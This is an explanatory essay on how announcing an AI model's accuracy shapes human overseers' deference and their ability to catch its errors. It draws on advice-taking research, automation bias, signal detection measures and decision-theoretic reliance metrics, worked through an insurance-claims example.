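# How Stated Model Reliability Affects Human Overseers' Deference and Error Detection

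## What advice-taking experiments are and how overseeing a model resembles them

Organizations that use AI models for routine decisions often ask a person to check the results. Suppose a model marks insurance claims as covered or not covered, and an employee, the overseer, can accept, correct or reject each decision. The insurer has told her that the model is 95% accurate. She opens a water damage claim that the model has marked as covered, but the damage looks to her like it was caused by a slow leak, which the policy excludes. Either the model is wrong or she has misread the file. The 95% figure gives her a reason to doubt her own reading. If the model is wrong, that figure may lead her to approve a payment she would otherwise have stopped.

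Psychologists have studied a situation much like this one for about thirty years. In a judge-adviser experiment, a person (the judge) answers a question, sees someone else's answer (the advice) and then gives a final answer. Researchers usually credit the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The literature is now large. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 alone, from both laboratories and organizations. Most of the laboratory studies measure deference, which here means how far the judge's final answer moves to, or stays with, the adviser's answer.

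### The procedure and the standard result

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical version. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own first estimate and an adviser's estimate, which the computer had picked at random from fifty answers to that question in an earlier study. After seeing both, they typed a final estimate. Yaniv paid a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, to give the students a reason to use the advice well. He never showed them the correct dates.

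The usual measure of deference in such experiments is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 100, the advice is 200 and the final estimate is 130, the weight is 30/100, or 0.30. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it outright scores 1. The measure has defects, such as being undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, but most researchers in the field report it.

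Yaniv's students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. A weight of 0.5 is the natural benchmark here because judges and advisers were about equally accurate (mean errors of 56 and 50 years), and averaging two independent guesses partly cancels their errors. In Yaniv's sample question, the student first guesses 1905 for the opening of the canal and the adviser guesses 1830. The midpoint falls between 1867 and 1868, and the canal opened in 1869. A student who moved 27% of the way toward the adviser's guess would have answered 1885.

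The students still gained from the advice, and their mean error fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight on the advice would have been 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave it. He then recalculated every final answer with the weight raised by 0.17, and the error fell by only another 3 to 6 percent. The exact weight therefore mattered much less than giving the advice some weight.

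Other experiments found an effect in the same direction. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) report that people typically move about 30% of the way toward the advice, and further when experimenters describe the adviser as an expert. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues tabulated 40 advice experiments, and every experiment had at least one condition in which the weight on advice was below 0.5. Paying people for accuracy reduces this underweighting of advice but does not eliminate it.

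In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert, so 30% should not be treated as a constant that carries over to AI. Many AI studies also use questions whose answers don't lie on a numerical scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a wave of studies around 2020 that applied the judge-adviser framework to AI, mostly with models that predict a single label, such as "covered". Studies with such questions often measure the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements between person and model in which the person adopts the model's answer.

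### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger called this pattern egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). The best-known explanation, which Yaniv set out in the 2004 paper, is that a judge has access to the reasons for her own estimate but not for the adviser's, so her own seems better supported. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more evidence for their own estimates. As predicted, the more accurate half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. In a second study, the more accurate half also gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimates, with a weight of 0.33 for near advice and 0.17 for far advice.

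Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries and later showed them their answers next to those of another participant. On one question they switched the labels, so that the "other participant's" answer was really the person's own and the answer labeled as the person's own was a number the researchers had supplied. About three quarters of the participants did not notice. If people favor their own answers because they remember the reasons for them, these participants should have switched to the "advice", which was really their own answer. On average they moved only 39% of the way toward it. In a second experiment, which drew both numbers from the participant's own earlier answers, participants moved 26% of the way. When they were told to answer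 as fast as possible, which left little time to invent reasons, they moved 22%.

So merely believing that an answer is one's own accounts for much of the discounting. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people discount what others tell them by default, because other people's interests rarely match their own, and that trust or a good argument can override the default. Morin and colleagues doubt this, because people seem to trust one another more in a family of experiments where players know that later players will see their guesses, whereas a guard against manipulation would predict less trust. They conclude that no single explanation covers all the findings. Discounting may also not be an error. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but points out that they also have to live outside the laboratory, where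 too much trust can do them serious harm.

The dispute matters for oversight. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, overseers will defer more to a model that writes out its reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound. If they discount it because they feel ownership of their own answers, an overseer has some protection when she commits to an answer first, but little when she starts from the model's.

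### Three cues to reliability

The judges in Yaniv's study had almost no information about their advisers, who were anonymous students. An overseer usually has more information about the model. Stated accuracy is the overall share of correct outputs she has heard the model achieves, here the insurer's 95%. Observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs she sees, or learns of through feedback, while working with the model. Case confidence is the model's reported probability of being right on one case, such as 70% on the water-damage claim.

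A model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and its confidence in a given case can conflict, and they affect people differently. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied all three in one experiment, in which people predicted whether a participant in a speed-dating event would want to see a date again. For each of 40 profiles, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and confidence score, and decided again. Stated and observed accuracy both affected how willing people were to follow the model. The confidence score changed how likely they thought the model was to be right but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that the effect of stated accuracy can change with the accuracy people observe.

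Each cue has its own weakness. Stated accuracy comes from test cases that may differ from current work, and a model's confidence scores may not match its results. Observed accuracy depends on feedback that many overseers never get. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. An overseer who never finds out which of her approvals were mistakes is in much the same position.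 She will not learn the model's accuracy from more conversations, even if she comes to feel that she knows the model well.

### Automation bias

The research on discounting suggests that people trust advisers too little, whereas research on automated systems has mostly focused on people trusting them too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It takes two forms, both known from aviation and other monitoring work before today's AI existed. A person may act on a wrong output, as the overseer does if she approves the water-damage claim despite her own better reading of it. Or she may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a forged receipt in a claim that the model passed without comment.

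It differs from two related terms, over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs that the person would have judged correctly without the model, and under-reliance is rejecting correct outputs that the person should have accepted. An overseer can make both errors in the same afternoon.

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of automation bias with generative AI, and say the bias seems to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In their main example, a randomized experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they held a more favorable view of AI. The report also cites a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumors without AI had dropped by about 6% after three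 months of working with it, which raises the possibility that overseeing AI weakens the skills needed to do it well. The evidence has large gaps because researchers have little access to records of how people use these systems at work, and few studies follow the same users for long.

Whether people ignore good advice or accept bad advice probably depends partly on whether they form their own answer before seeing the advice, and on how much effort it takes to disagree. Yaniv's students had already worked out an answer, and keeping it took no effort. In the annotation experiment, which is closer to most overseers' situation, a suggestion was already on the screen, and in some conditions overruling it took work.

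### Where the comparison with oversight is weak

The claims overseer sees the word "covered" before she has read the file, so she may never form an estimate of her own to weigh against it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) compared judges who held prior opinions with "blindfolded" judges, who could not form one. According to the abstract, the blindfolded group weighed other people's opinions without bias and gave more accurate estimates. This is an argument for suspending judgment when the goal is the best possible estimate. It is less reassuring for an employer who wants an independent check, because the stubbornness that made the other judges somewhat less accurate might also have led them to question a wrong answer.

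Errors may also be much rarer at work than in the laboratory. In a batch of 40 claims, a model that is 95% accurate makes about two mistakes. When targets are rare, people searching for them more often conclude that nothing is there and miss a larger share of them, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) adds that extra reviewers may not fix this, since people who see the same low rate of positives tend to err in the same direction. An experiment in which half of the model's outputs are wrong will therefore tend to overstate how well overseers catch errors at work.

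The benchmark of moving halfway depends on the judge and adviser being equals. A model may have far more knowledge than the person checking it, so moving most of the way could be right, and near-total agreement would not by itself prove automation bias. A model can also argue for its answer, whereas Yaniv's participants saw their advice as numbers on a screen. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, but found only limited evidence that the model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. This makes it harder for a less knowledgeable overseer to tell whether a model has more knowledge or merely explains well.

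The most serious mismatch is in how success is measured. A judge succeeds by giving a good final answer. An overseer who approves everything from a 95% accurate model makes the correct decision 95% of the time, so she would score highly in a judge-adviser experiment. But her catch rate, the share of the model's wrong outputs that she rejects, would be zero. Her employer hired her to catch the 5% of outputs that are wrong, and could have had the same 95% accuracy without her.

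There is less evidence on how well overseers detect errors, and what there is isn't encouraging. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, at roughly the same rate for false statements and omissions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch errors. Better displays may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people who checked a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and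 the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their verdicts, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

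## Measuring deference separately from error detection

Suppose the insurer wants to know how an accuracy announcement has affected its overseers. The easiest figures to collect are the agreement rate (the share of outputs that overseers accept), the switch rate and the weight of advice. All three measure how much overseers follow the model, but none takes the correct answer into account. An overseer can therefore get the same score whether the model they follow is right or wrong.

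*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with ten yes-or-no cases, seven of which the model gets right. If the overseer accepts only the seven right outputs, all ten of her final answers are correct. If she accepts the three wrong outputs and four of the right ones, only four of her final answers are correct. Her agreement rate is 70% either way, which matches the model's accuracy, so an employer who checked only how much she accepted would be equally happy with both results.

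The switch rate also fails to separate deference from error detection. Suppose an overseer judges a batch of claims before seeing the model's answers. They disagree on 40 claims, of which the model is right on 26 and the overseer on 14. She then adopts the model's answer on 20 of the 40, a switch rate of 50%. Those 20 switches could all be on claims the model had right, in which case she kept all 14 of her correct answers, or they could include all 14 claims she had right, in which case she abandoned every correct answer. The switch rate also omits claims on which she and the model made the same mistake, because it covers only disagreements.

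### What an average weight can hide

The weight of advice also does not measure whether the advice was good, and its average does not show how deference varies among overseers. For example, ten overseers might each correctly value a repair at $1,000 while the model values it at $2,000. If each overseer moves 30% of the way to the model's figure, the insurer makes ten payments of $1,300. If seven ignore the model and three adopt its figure, the insurer makes seven correct payments and three that are $1,000 too high. The average weight is 0.30 and the total overpayment is $3,000 in both cases, but an auditor looking for payments that are off by more than $500 would find none in the first case and three in the second.

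Real data usually contain a mixture of responses to advice. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, list among the field's core findings that the weight people place on advice peaks at 0%, 50% and 100%. People often ignore the advice, split the difference or adopt the advice outright, so a mean weight of 0.30 may describe few of their decisions.

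Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a statistical model built for such data, the dual-hurdle model. It begins with a choice between declining the advice (a weight of 0), adopting it (a weight of 1) and compromising, and estimates a probability for each. Only when someone compromises does it go on to estimate how far that person moves, using a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The average weight is then

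average weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight among compromises

If people decline the advice half the time, adopt it 10% of the time and otherwise move halfway toward it, the average weight on the advice is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.30. Because the choice among these responses and the size of the compromise have separate predictors, a researcher can ask which of them an announcement changed.

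Some effects come from people's choice of whether to use advice, and others from how far they move toward it when they compromise. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed experiments in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people. They found that people adopted the algorithm's advice more often but did not move further toward it when they compromised. In a task about distances between European capitals, people gave little weight to advice that was close to their own estimate, mainly because they declined it. The general underweighting of advice in that task came from how far people moved when they compromised. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used its own two-step model and similarly found that whether advice came from a person or an AI affected how likely people were to use it, but made little difference to how they used it once they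 did.

A higher mean weight on advice can come from adopting it outright more often or from averaging more often, and the mean alone does not show which. Schultze and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which Japanese students gave advice more weight than French students did because they more often adopted it outright. Some of the questions, such as the year the Empire State Building was completed, were probably harder for the Japanese students. Schultze and Chen therefore designed a task that needs no local knowledge, in which people estimate a city's annual rainfall from a few imperfect measurements. Their Chinese participants also gave advice more weight than their German participants did, but because they more often averaged.

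It isn't safe to assume that the mixture of responses found in earlier studies will hold in a new one. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mixture varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. When cleaning data, researchers commonly set weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which makes the peaks at 0 and 1 taller. Schultze and Chen warn that this can also inflate the average weight when the advice is useless.

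When a claim is either covered or not covered, the overseer must either adopt the model's answer or keep her own. An accuracy figure can change her decisions only by changing how often she does each. The outcome then depends on which outputs she accepts.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

To measure deference separately from error detection, an employer needs a set of outputs with known right answers. The employer can then compare the catch rate, which is the share of the model's incorrect outputs that the overseer rejects, with the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Neither rate is much use alone, because an overseer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% and one who approves everything has a false rejection rate of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly argues that tests of how well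 people work with AI should include statements that are surprising but true, because a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system that evaluates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors among the system's outputs and asked the experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They could also revise their own ratings, and did so for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct outputs. The revisions alone would suggest that the experts could hardly tell correct outputs from planted errors.

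An employer therefore has to decide in advance which action counts as a rejection. A note of doubt in the file should not count if it does not stop the payment, even though it shows that the overseer noticed something. The type of answer also matters. On yes-or-no claims, an overseer who rejects a wrong output automatically has the right answer. If the output is a letter or a dollar amount, she may catch the error but make another when correcting it, in which case the catch rate will overstate the quality of the final work.

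### Discrimination and the criterion

Announcing a model's reliability will often move the rates at which overseers catch errors and reject correct outputs in the same direction. If both rates fall, overseers may have become worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, or they may only have become less willing to object. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for human oversight of both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

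The theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong outputs arouse and the average that correct outputs arouse, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from the two rates:

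d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet) converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the overseer rejects correct outputs as often as wrong ones. The value of c is positive when she is reluctant to object and negative when she objects readily.

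Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses an example from memory research to show why percent correct is not enough. One person recognizes 84% of the faces he has studied and wrongly claims to recognize 16% of new faces. Another recognizes 98% but also claims to recognize half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they distinguish studied faces from new ones equally well. Their scores differ, at 84% and 74% correct, because the second person is readier to say yes, with a criterion of −1 instead of 0.

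The formulas above count rejecting a wrong output as a hit, whereas *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts following correct advice as a hit. For the same set of cases, d′ is identical under both definitions but c changes sign, so a positive c in that paper means that people tend to reject the advice.

Other studies measure how AI advice affects people's judgments, but not whether people catch the model's errors. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with AI help that was right 70% of the time. The criterion, which is how much evidence people needed before saying the theme was present, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that received AI recommendations than in the group without AI. Accuracy and discrimination (d′) did not differ detectably between conditions.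 People who knew more about the task had better discrimination, but their criterion was no different. These results suggest that AI advice can change how much evidence people require without visibly changing their accuracy, and that expertise may not prevent this.

An overseer who catches every error, or none, has a rate of 1 or 0, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to the count of rejections and one to the number of cases, so that 20 catches out of 20 becomes 20.5/21, or 0.976. Wixted uses a slightly different correction that gives 0.975. With only five wrong outputs, the choice of correction would matter more, and a larger test would be better than either correction.

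The other difficulty is that d′ assumes suspicion varies as much among wrong outputs as among correct ones. If it doesn't, changing only the threshold will also change d′ somewhat. Wixted describes the area under the ROC curve as often the more robust measure in applied work. That curve plots the catch rate against the false rejection rate as the threshold moves. Estimating it requires graded answers, such as a rating of how doubtful each output seems, rather than just accept or reject.

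### A worked example

A model is right on 180 of 200 yes-or-no claims. One group of overseers reviews the claims, and then a similar group reviews them after being told that the model is 90% accurate.

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (catch rate) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct outputs rejected (false rejection rate) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
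| Outputs accepted (agreement rate) | 152 of 200 (76%) | 174 of 200 (87%) |
| Correct final decisions | 156 of 200 (78%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Final accuracy has risen by seven points, so the announcement looks like a success, but the overseers now catch a third fewer errors. Their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, has barely changed, and the difference is too small to interpret with only 20 wrong outputs. Their criterion has clearly shifted, so they now have to be more suspicious of an output before they object to it.

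More acceptance alone could have produced the whole gain in accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues show that even when people cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones at all, their accuracy rises steadily with the share they accept, provided the model is right more than half the time. Someone who accepted a random 76% of these outputs would be right on about 71% of the claims, and accepting a random 87% would raise that by nine points, to about 80%.

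The announcement led to 4 more missed errors and 18 fewer false rejections, so it helped if a missed error costs less than 4.5 times (18/4) as much as a false rejection. The insurer could also drop the review and approve everything, which would give 90% accuracy but miss all 20 errors. That is the cheapest option if a missed error costs less than 2.25 times as much as a false rejection. Between 2.25 and 4.5 times, review after the announcement is cheapest.

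The ratio depends heavily on what happens to a rejected claim. If a rejection reverses the decision, a false rejection leaves the insurer with a wrong decision, just as a missed error does, so a ratio above 4.5 would need some special reason. If rejected claims go to a second reviewer who always gets them right, a false rejection takes only that reviewer's time. The only wrong decisions left are the missed errors, so the same choices by the same overseers now give lower final accuracy after the announcement (94%) than before it (96%).

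### How people can under-use advice and still over-rely on it

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it and it was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When they disagreed and it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases and gave it up in the other 20%. (In the datasets where nobody answered the same question twice, the researchers inferred these figures by comparing groups with and without advice.)

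These figures imply that people switched answers about 29% of the time overall, which looks like stubbornness. They also over-relied on the AI, abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one in one case in five. Both can be true because the results come from different cases. People resisted the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, and only slightly more often when it was wrong.

People who keep 80% of their correct answers when the AI is wrong can still miss more than half of its mistakes. The AI made 23 mistakes in every 100 cases. The person had the right answer in about 13 of those cases and kept it in about ten. In the remaining ten of the 23 cases, the person had made the same mistake as the AI, so they had no disagreement to notice. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assumed, they catch only about 45% of the AI's mistakes.

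Counting all cases also reverses the apparent bias. These averages give a criterion of about −0.6 on disagreements alone, which indicates that people object readily, but about +0.5 over all outputs, which indicates that they seldom object. Both values are correct, so a reported criterion is close to useless unless the report states which cases it covers.

Over-reliance can also concentrate in the hardest cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got 76 wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong, though the 5-point gain was not statistically significant. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The researchers most needed independent human judgment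 on these questions. In a large batch of mostly easy cases, such behavior would hardly affect the average.

### Scoring whether reliance was appropriate

Several researchers have tried to build correctness into the measure of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts initial disagreements between a person and the AI into four outcomes. When the AI is right and the person is wrong, switching to the AI's answer counts as correct AI reliance, and not switching counts as incorrect self-reliance. When the AI is wrong and the person is right, not switching counts as correct self-reliance, and switching counts as over-reliance. Researchers usually turn these counts into two scores: the share of correct advice that people adopt when they started out wrong, and the share of wrong advice that they resist when they started out right. For Berger and colleagues' data, the first score is 34%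 and the second is 80%.

These scores are much better than a switch rate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching because they judged that these measures do not capture appropriate reliance. They still found three different views of appropriate reliance among the remaining 22 studies. Twenty of the 22 used a sequential procedure and 20 used novices, which limits what they can show about a trained employee who starts from the model's answer.

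Like the switch rate, the scores leave out mistakes that the overseer and the model share, and they don't account for the consequences of each decision. They also depend on whether the model turned out to be right, which the overseer couldn't know when she decided. Suppose she has good reason to think that the model is 90% likely to be right on a claim and that she is probably mistaken. She should usually follow the model, but in the one case in ten where it is wrong, the score will count her sensible decision as over-reliance.

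Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid the hindsight problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds but not the correct answers. They measure reliance by the switch rate, which is how often a person picks the AI's answer over their own. The ideal decision-maker sees the case and both answers, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Her switch rate is the appropriate level of reliance, and someone with a higher rate over-relies.

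The 40 disputed claims from earlier illustrate the measure. Suppose 20 of them are routine, and the model is right on 90% of those. The other 20 involve slow leaks, where the model is right only 40% of the time and the overseer is right the other 60%. Always following the model would settle 26 of the 40 correctly. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the routine claims and the overseer on the leaks, which gives 18 + 12 = 30 correct answers at a reliance level of 50%.

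A real overseer follows the model on 30 of the 40 claims, 15 of each type, and gets 23 right on average. If she had followed it equally often but chosen the claims well, she would have followed it on all 20 routine claims and 10 leaks, and got 28 right. Guo and colleagues call the gap between scores of 30 and 28 reliance loss, which here comes from following the model too often. The gap between 28 and 23 is discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong claims. (They divide both losses by 4, the most that combining the two sources could add to the score of the better one alone.) Persuading this overseer to trust the model less would recover at most two correct answers, while teaching her which claims to doubt would recover up to five.

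Separating deference from error detection changed the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI advice, and suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on the AI too much, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

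Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which one group saw the AI's accuracy and another saw a heatmap explaining its answer. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy figure. They suggest that the figure helped people tell when the AI was likely to outperform them. This is possible, but the figure was the same for every review, so it could not by itself show which reviews the AI was likely to get wrong. The AI was also so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their answers would have added little to its own.

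The decision-theoretic measure counts a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad unless the analyst weights them differently in the payoffs. It gives no catch rate, and its calculation of reliance leaves out mistakes that the person and the model share. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique, as insurance claims are. If the analyst treats the observed data as the true distribution, the "ideal" overseer gets all 40 disputed claims right, because each claim has occurred once and its outcome is known. Guo and colleagues guard against this by also grouping similar cases and estimating the odds within each group, which gives a lower and more realistic benchmark.

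Above all, the method needs each overseer's own answer, recorded before they see the model's. An insurer doesn't have these answers if its overseers open each file with the model's answer, such as "covered", already on the screen. It can still measure their catch and false rejection rates and use them to calculate d′ and the criterion.

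## Working out how much deference an accuracy figure warrants

To judge whether an overseer defers too much, an employer needs to know how much she should defer. That depends on the model's accuracy, her accuracy without the model, how often the two make the same mistakes, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Estimates on a numerical scale

Suppose the overseer and the model each estimate the cost of a repair. Neither is biased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and their errors are independent. If she gives the model's figure a weight of w, the error variance (average squared error) of her final estimate is (1 − w)²σₒ² + w²σₘ². Here σₒ and σₘ are the standard deviations of her errors and the model's, or roughly the size of a typical error. The variance is smallest when

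best weight on the model = σₒ² / (σₒ² + σₘ²)

If she and the model are equally accurate, the best weight on the model's estimate is 0.5, the benchmark for Yaniv's students. If her typical error is $400 and the model's is $200, the variances are 160,000 and 40,000 and the best weight is 0.8. Because the formula squares the errors, a model with half her typical error should get four times the weight of her own estimate. This weighting gives a typical error of $179, compared with $200 for the model alone. A plain average would give $224, which is worse than using the model's estimate alone.

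The overseer and the model read the same file, so an ambiguous photograph may mislead both of them. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

best weight on the model = (σₒ² − ρσₒσₘ) / (σₒ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₒσₘ)

If the two parties are equally accurate, correlation between their errors leaves the best weight at 0.5 but makes combining their estimates less useful. If one is more accurate, correlation shifts the best weight toward that party. In the repair example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the best weight on the model from 0.8 to 0.89, and the combined estimate's typical error is $196, only slightly smaller than the model's own. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model is 1, and her estimate adds nothing.

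When the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, the best weight on the model's figure exceeds 1, which means she should move past that figure, away from her own. This works because, if both make the same errors and hers are larger, the gap between their figures shows the direction of the shared error. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the general threshold, which is that the less accurate forecast gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger.

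I don't expect many employers to estimate such weights well, since forecasters have struggled to. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes large comparisons in which methods that ignored correlations did better than methods that tried to account for them, because correlations are hard to estimate from past errors. An insurer with a few hundred audited repairs is probably better off with the simple formula.

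### What happens when the overseer misjudges the difference

An employer can announce the model's typical error, but the overseer still has to guess her own. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out how much a wrong guess matters when errors are independent and unbiased. They compared weighting the two estimates by their perceived accuracy, averaging them, and choosing whichever seems more accurate. The table applies their formulas to the repair example. "Three times too favorably" means she misjudges the ratio of her error variance to the model's by a factor of three, in her own favor.

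| How she rates herself against the model | Typical error if she weights | If she averages | If she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | $179 | $224 | $200 |
| Three times too favorably | $206 | $224 | $200 |
| Five times too favorably | $239 | $224 | $400 |

In the last row, she wrongly believes that she is slightly better than the model. If she chooses between the two estimates, she keeps her own and loses all the benefit of the advice. If she weights them, the model's estimate still gets 44% of the weight, which limits the loss.

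Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting beats averaging unless the difference in ability is small or badly misjudged. Choosing beats weighting only when one party is much better and the judge recognizes which one but severely underestimates the gap, as in the second row. In one of their examples, the judge's error is 50% larger than the adviser's, and weighting still beats averaging if she misjudges the difference by 50% in either direction. (This holds if "error" means the standard deviation. If it means the variance, weighting does no better than averaging.)

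A rough idea of the model's reliability is usually good enough for numerical estimates. Misjudging reliability matters more for yes-or-no decisions, because the overseer has to choose between their own answer and the model's.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Let a be the model's accuracy and h the overseer's accuracy without the model. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the model is right and she is wrong in a share a(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse is true in a share h(1 − a). Therefore

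chance that the model is right, given disagreement = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

When a model is more accurate than its overseer, it is right in more than half of their disagreements. If an insurer's model is 95% accurate and the overseer is 90% accurate, the model is right in 68% of them. The 95% figure applies to a claim the overseer has not yet read. It no longer applies once she reads the claim and disagrees with the model, because her disagreement is evidence against the model.

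A majority vote among several models can also be less reliable in a particular case than its overall accuracy suggests. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider 14 independent advisers that are each right 70% of the time. The advisers' majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% when the vote splits 8 to 6.

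Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, provide figures for a real task, in which an AI system and paid human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the majority vote of the human raters on 80.6%. The formula gives

0.877 × 0.194 / (0.877 × 0.194 + 0.806 × 0.123) = 0.63

so when the AI and the human majority disagree, the AI is right about 63% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the AI was right on 60.5% and the humans on 71.3%. Now the formula gives

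0.605 × 0.287 / (0.605 × 0.287 + 0.713 × 0.395) = 0.38

Someone who had to settle these disagreements should side with the AI in general and with the humans on the low-confidence sentences.

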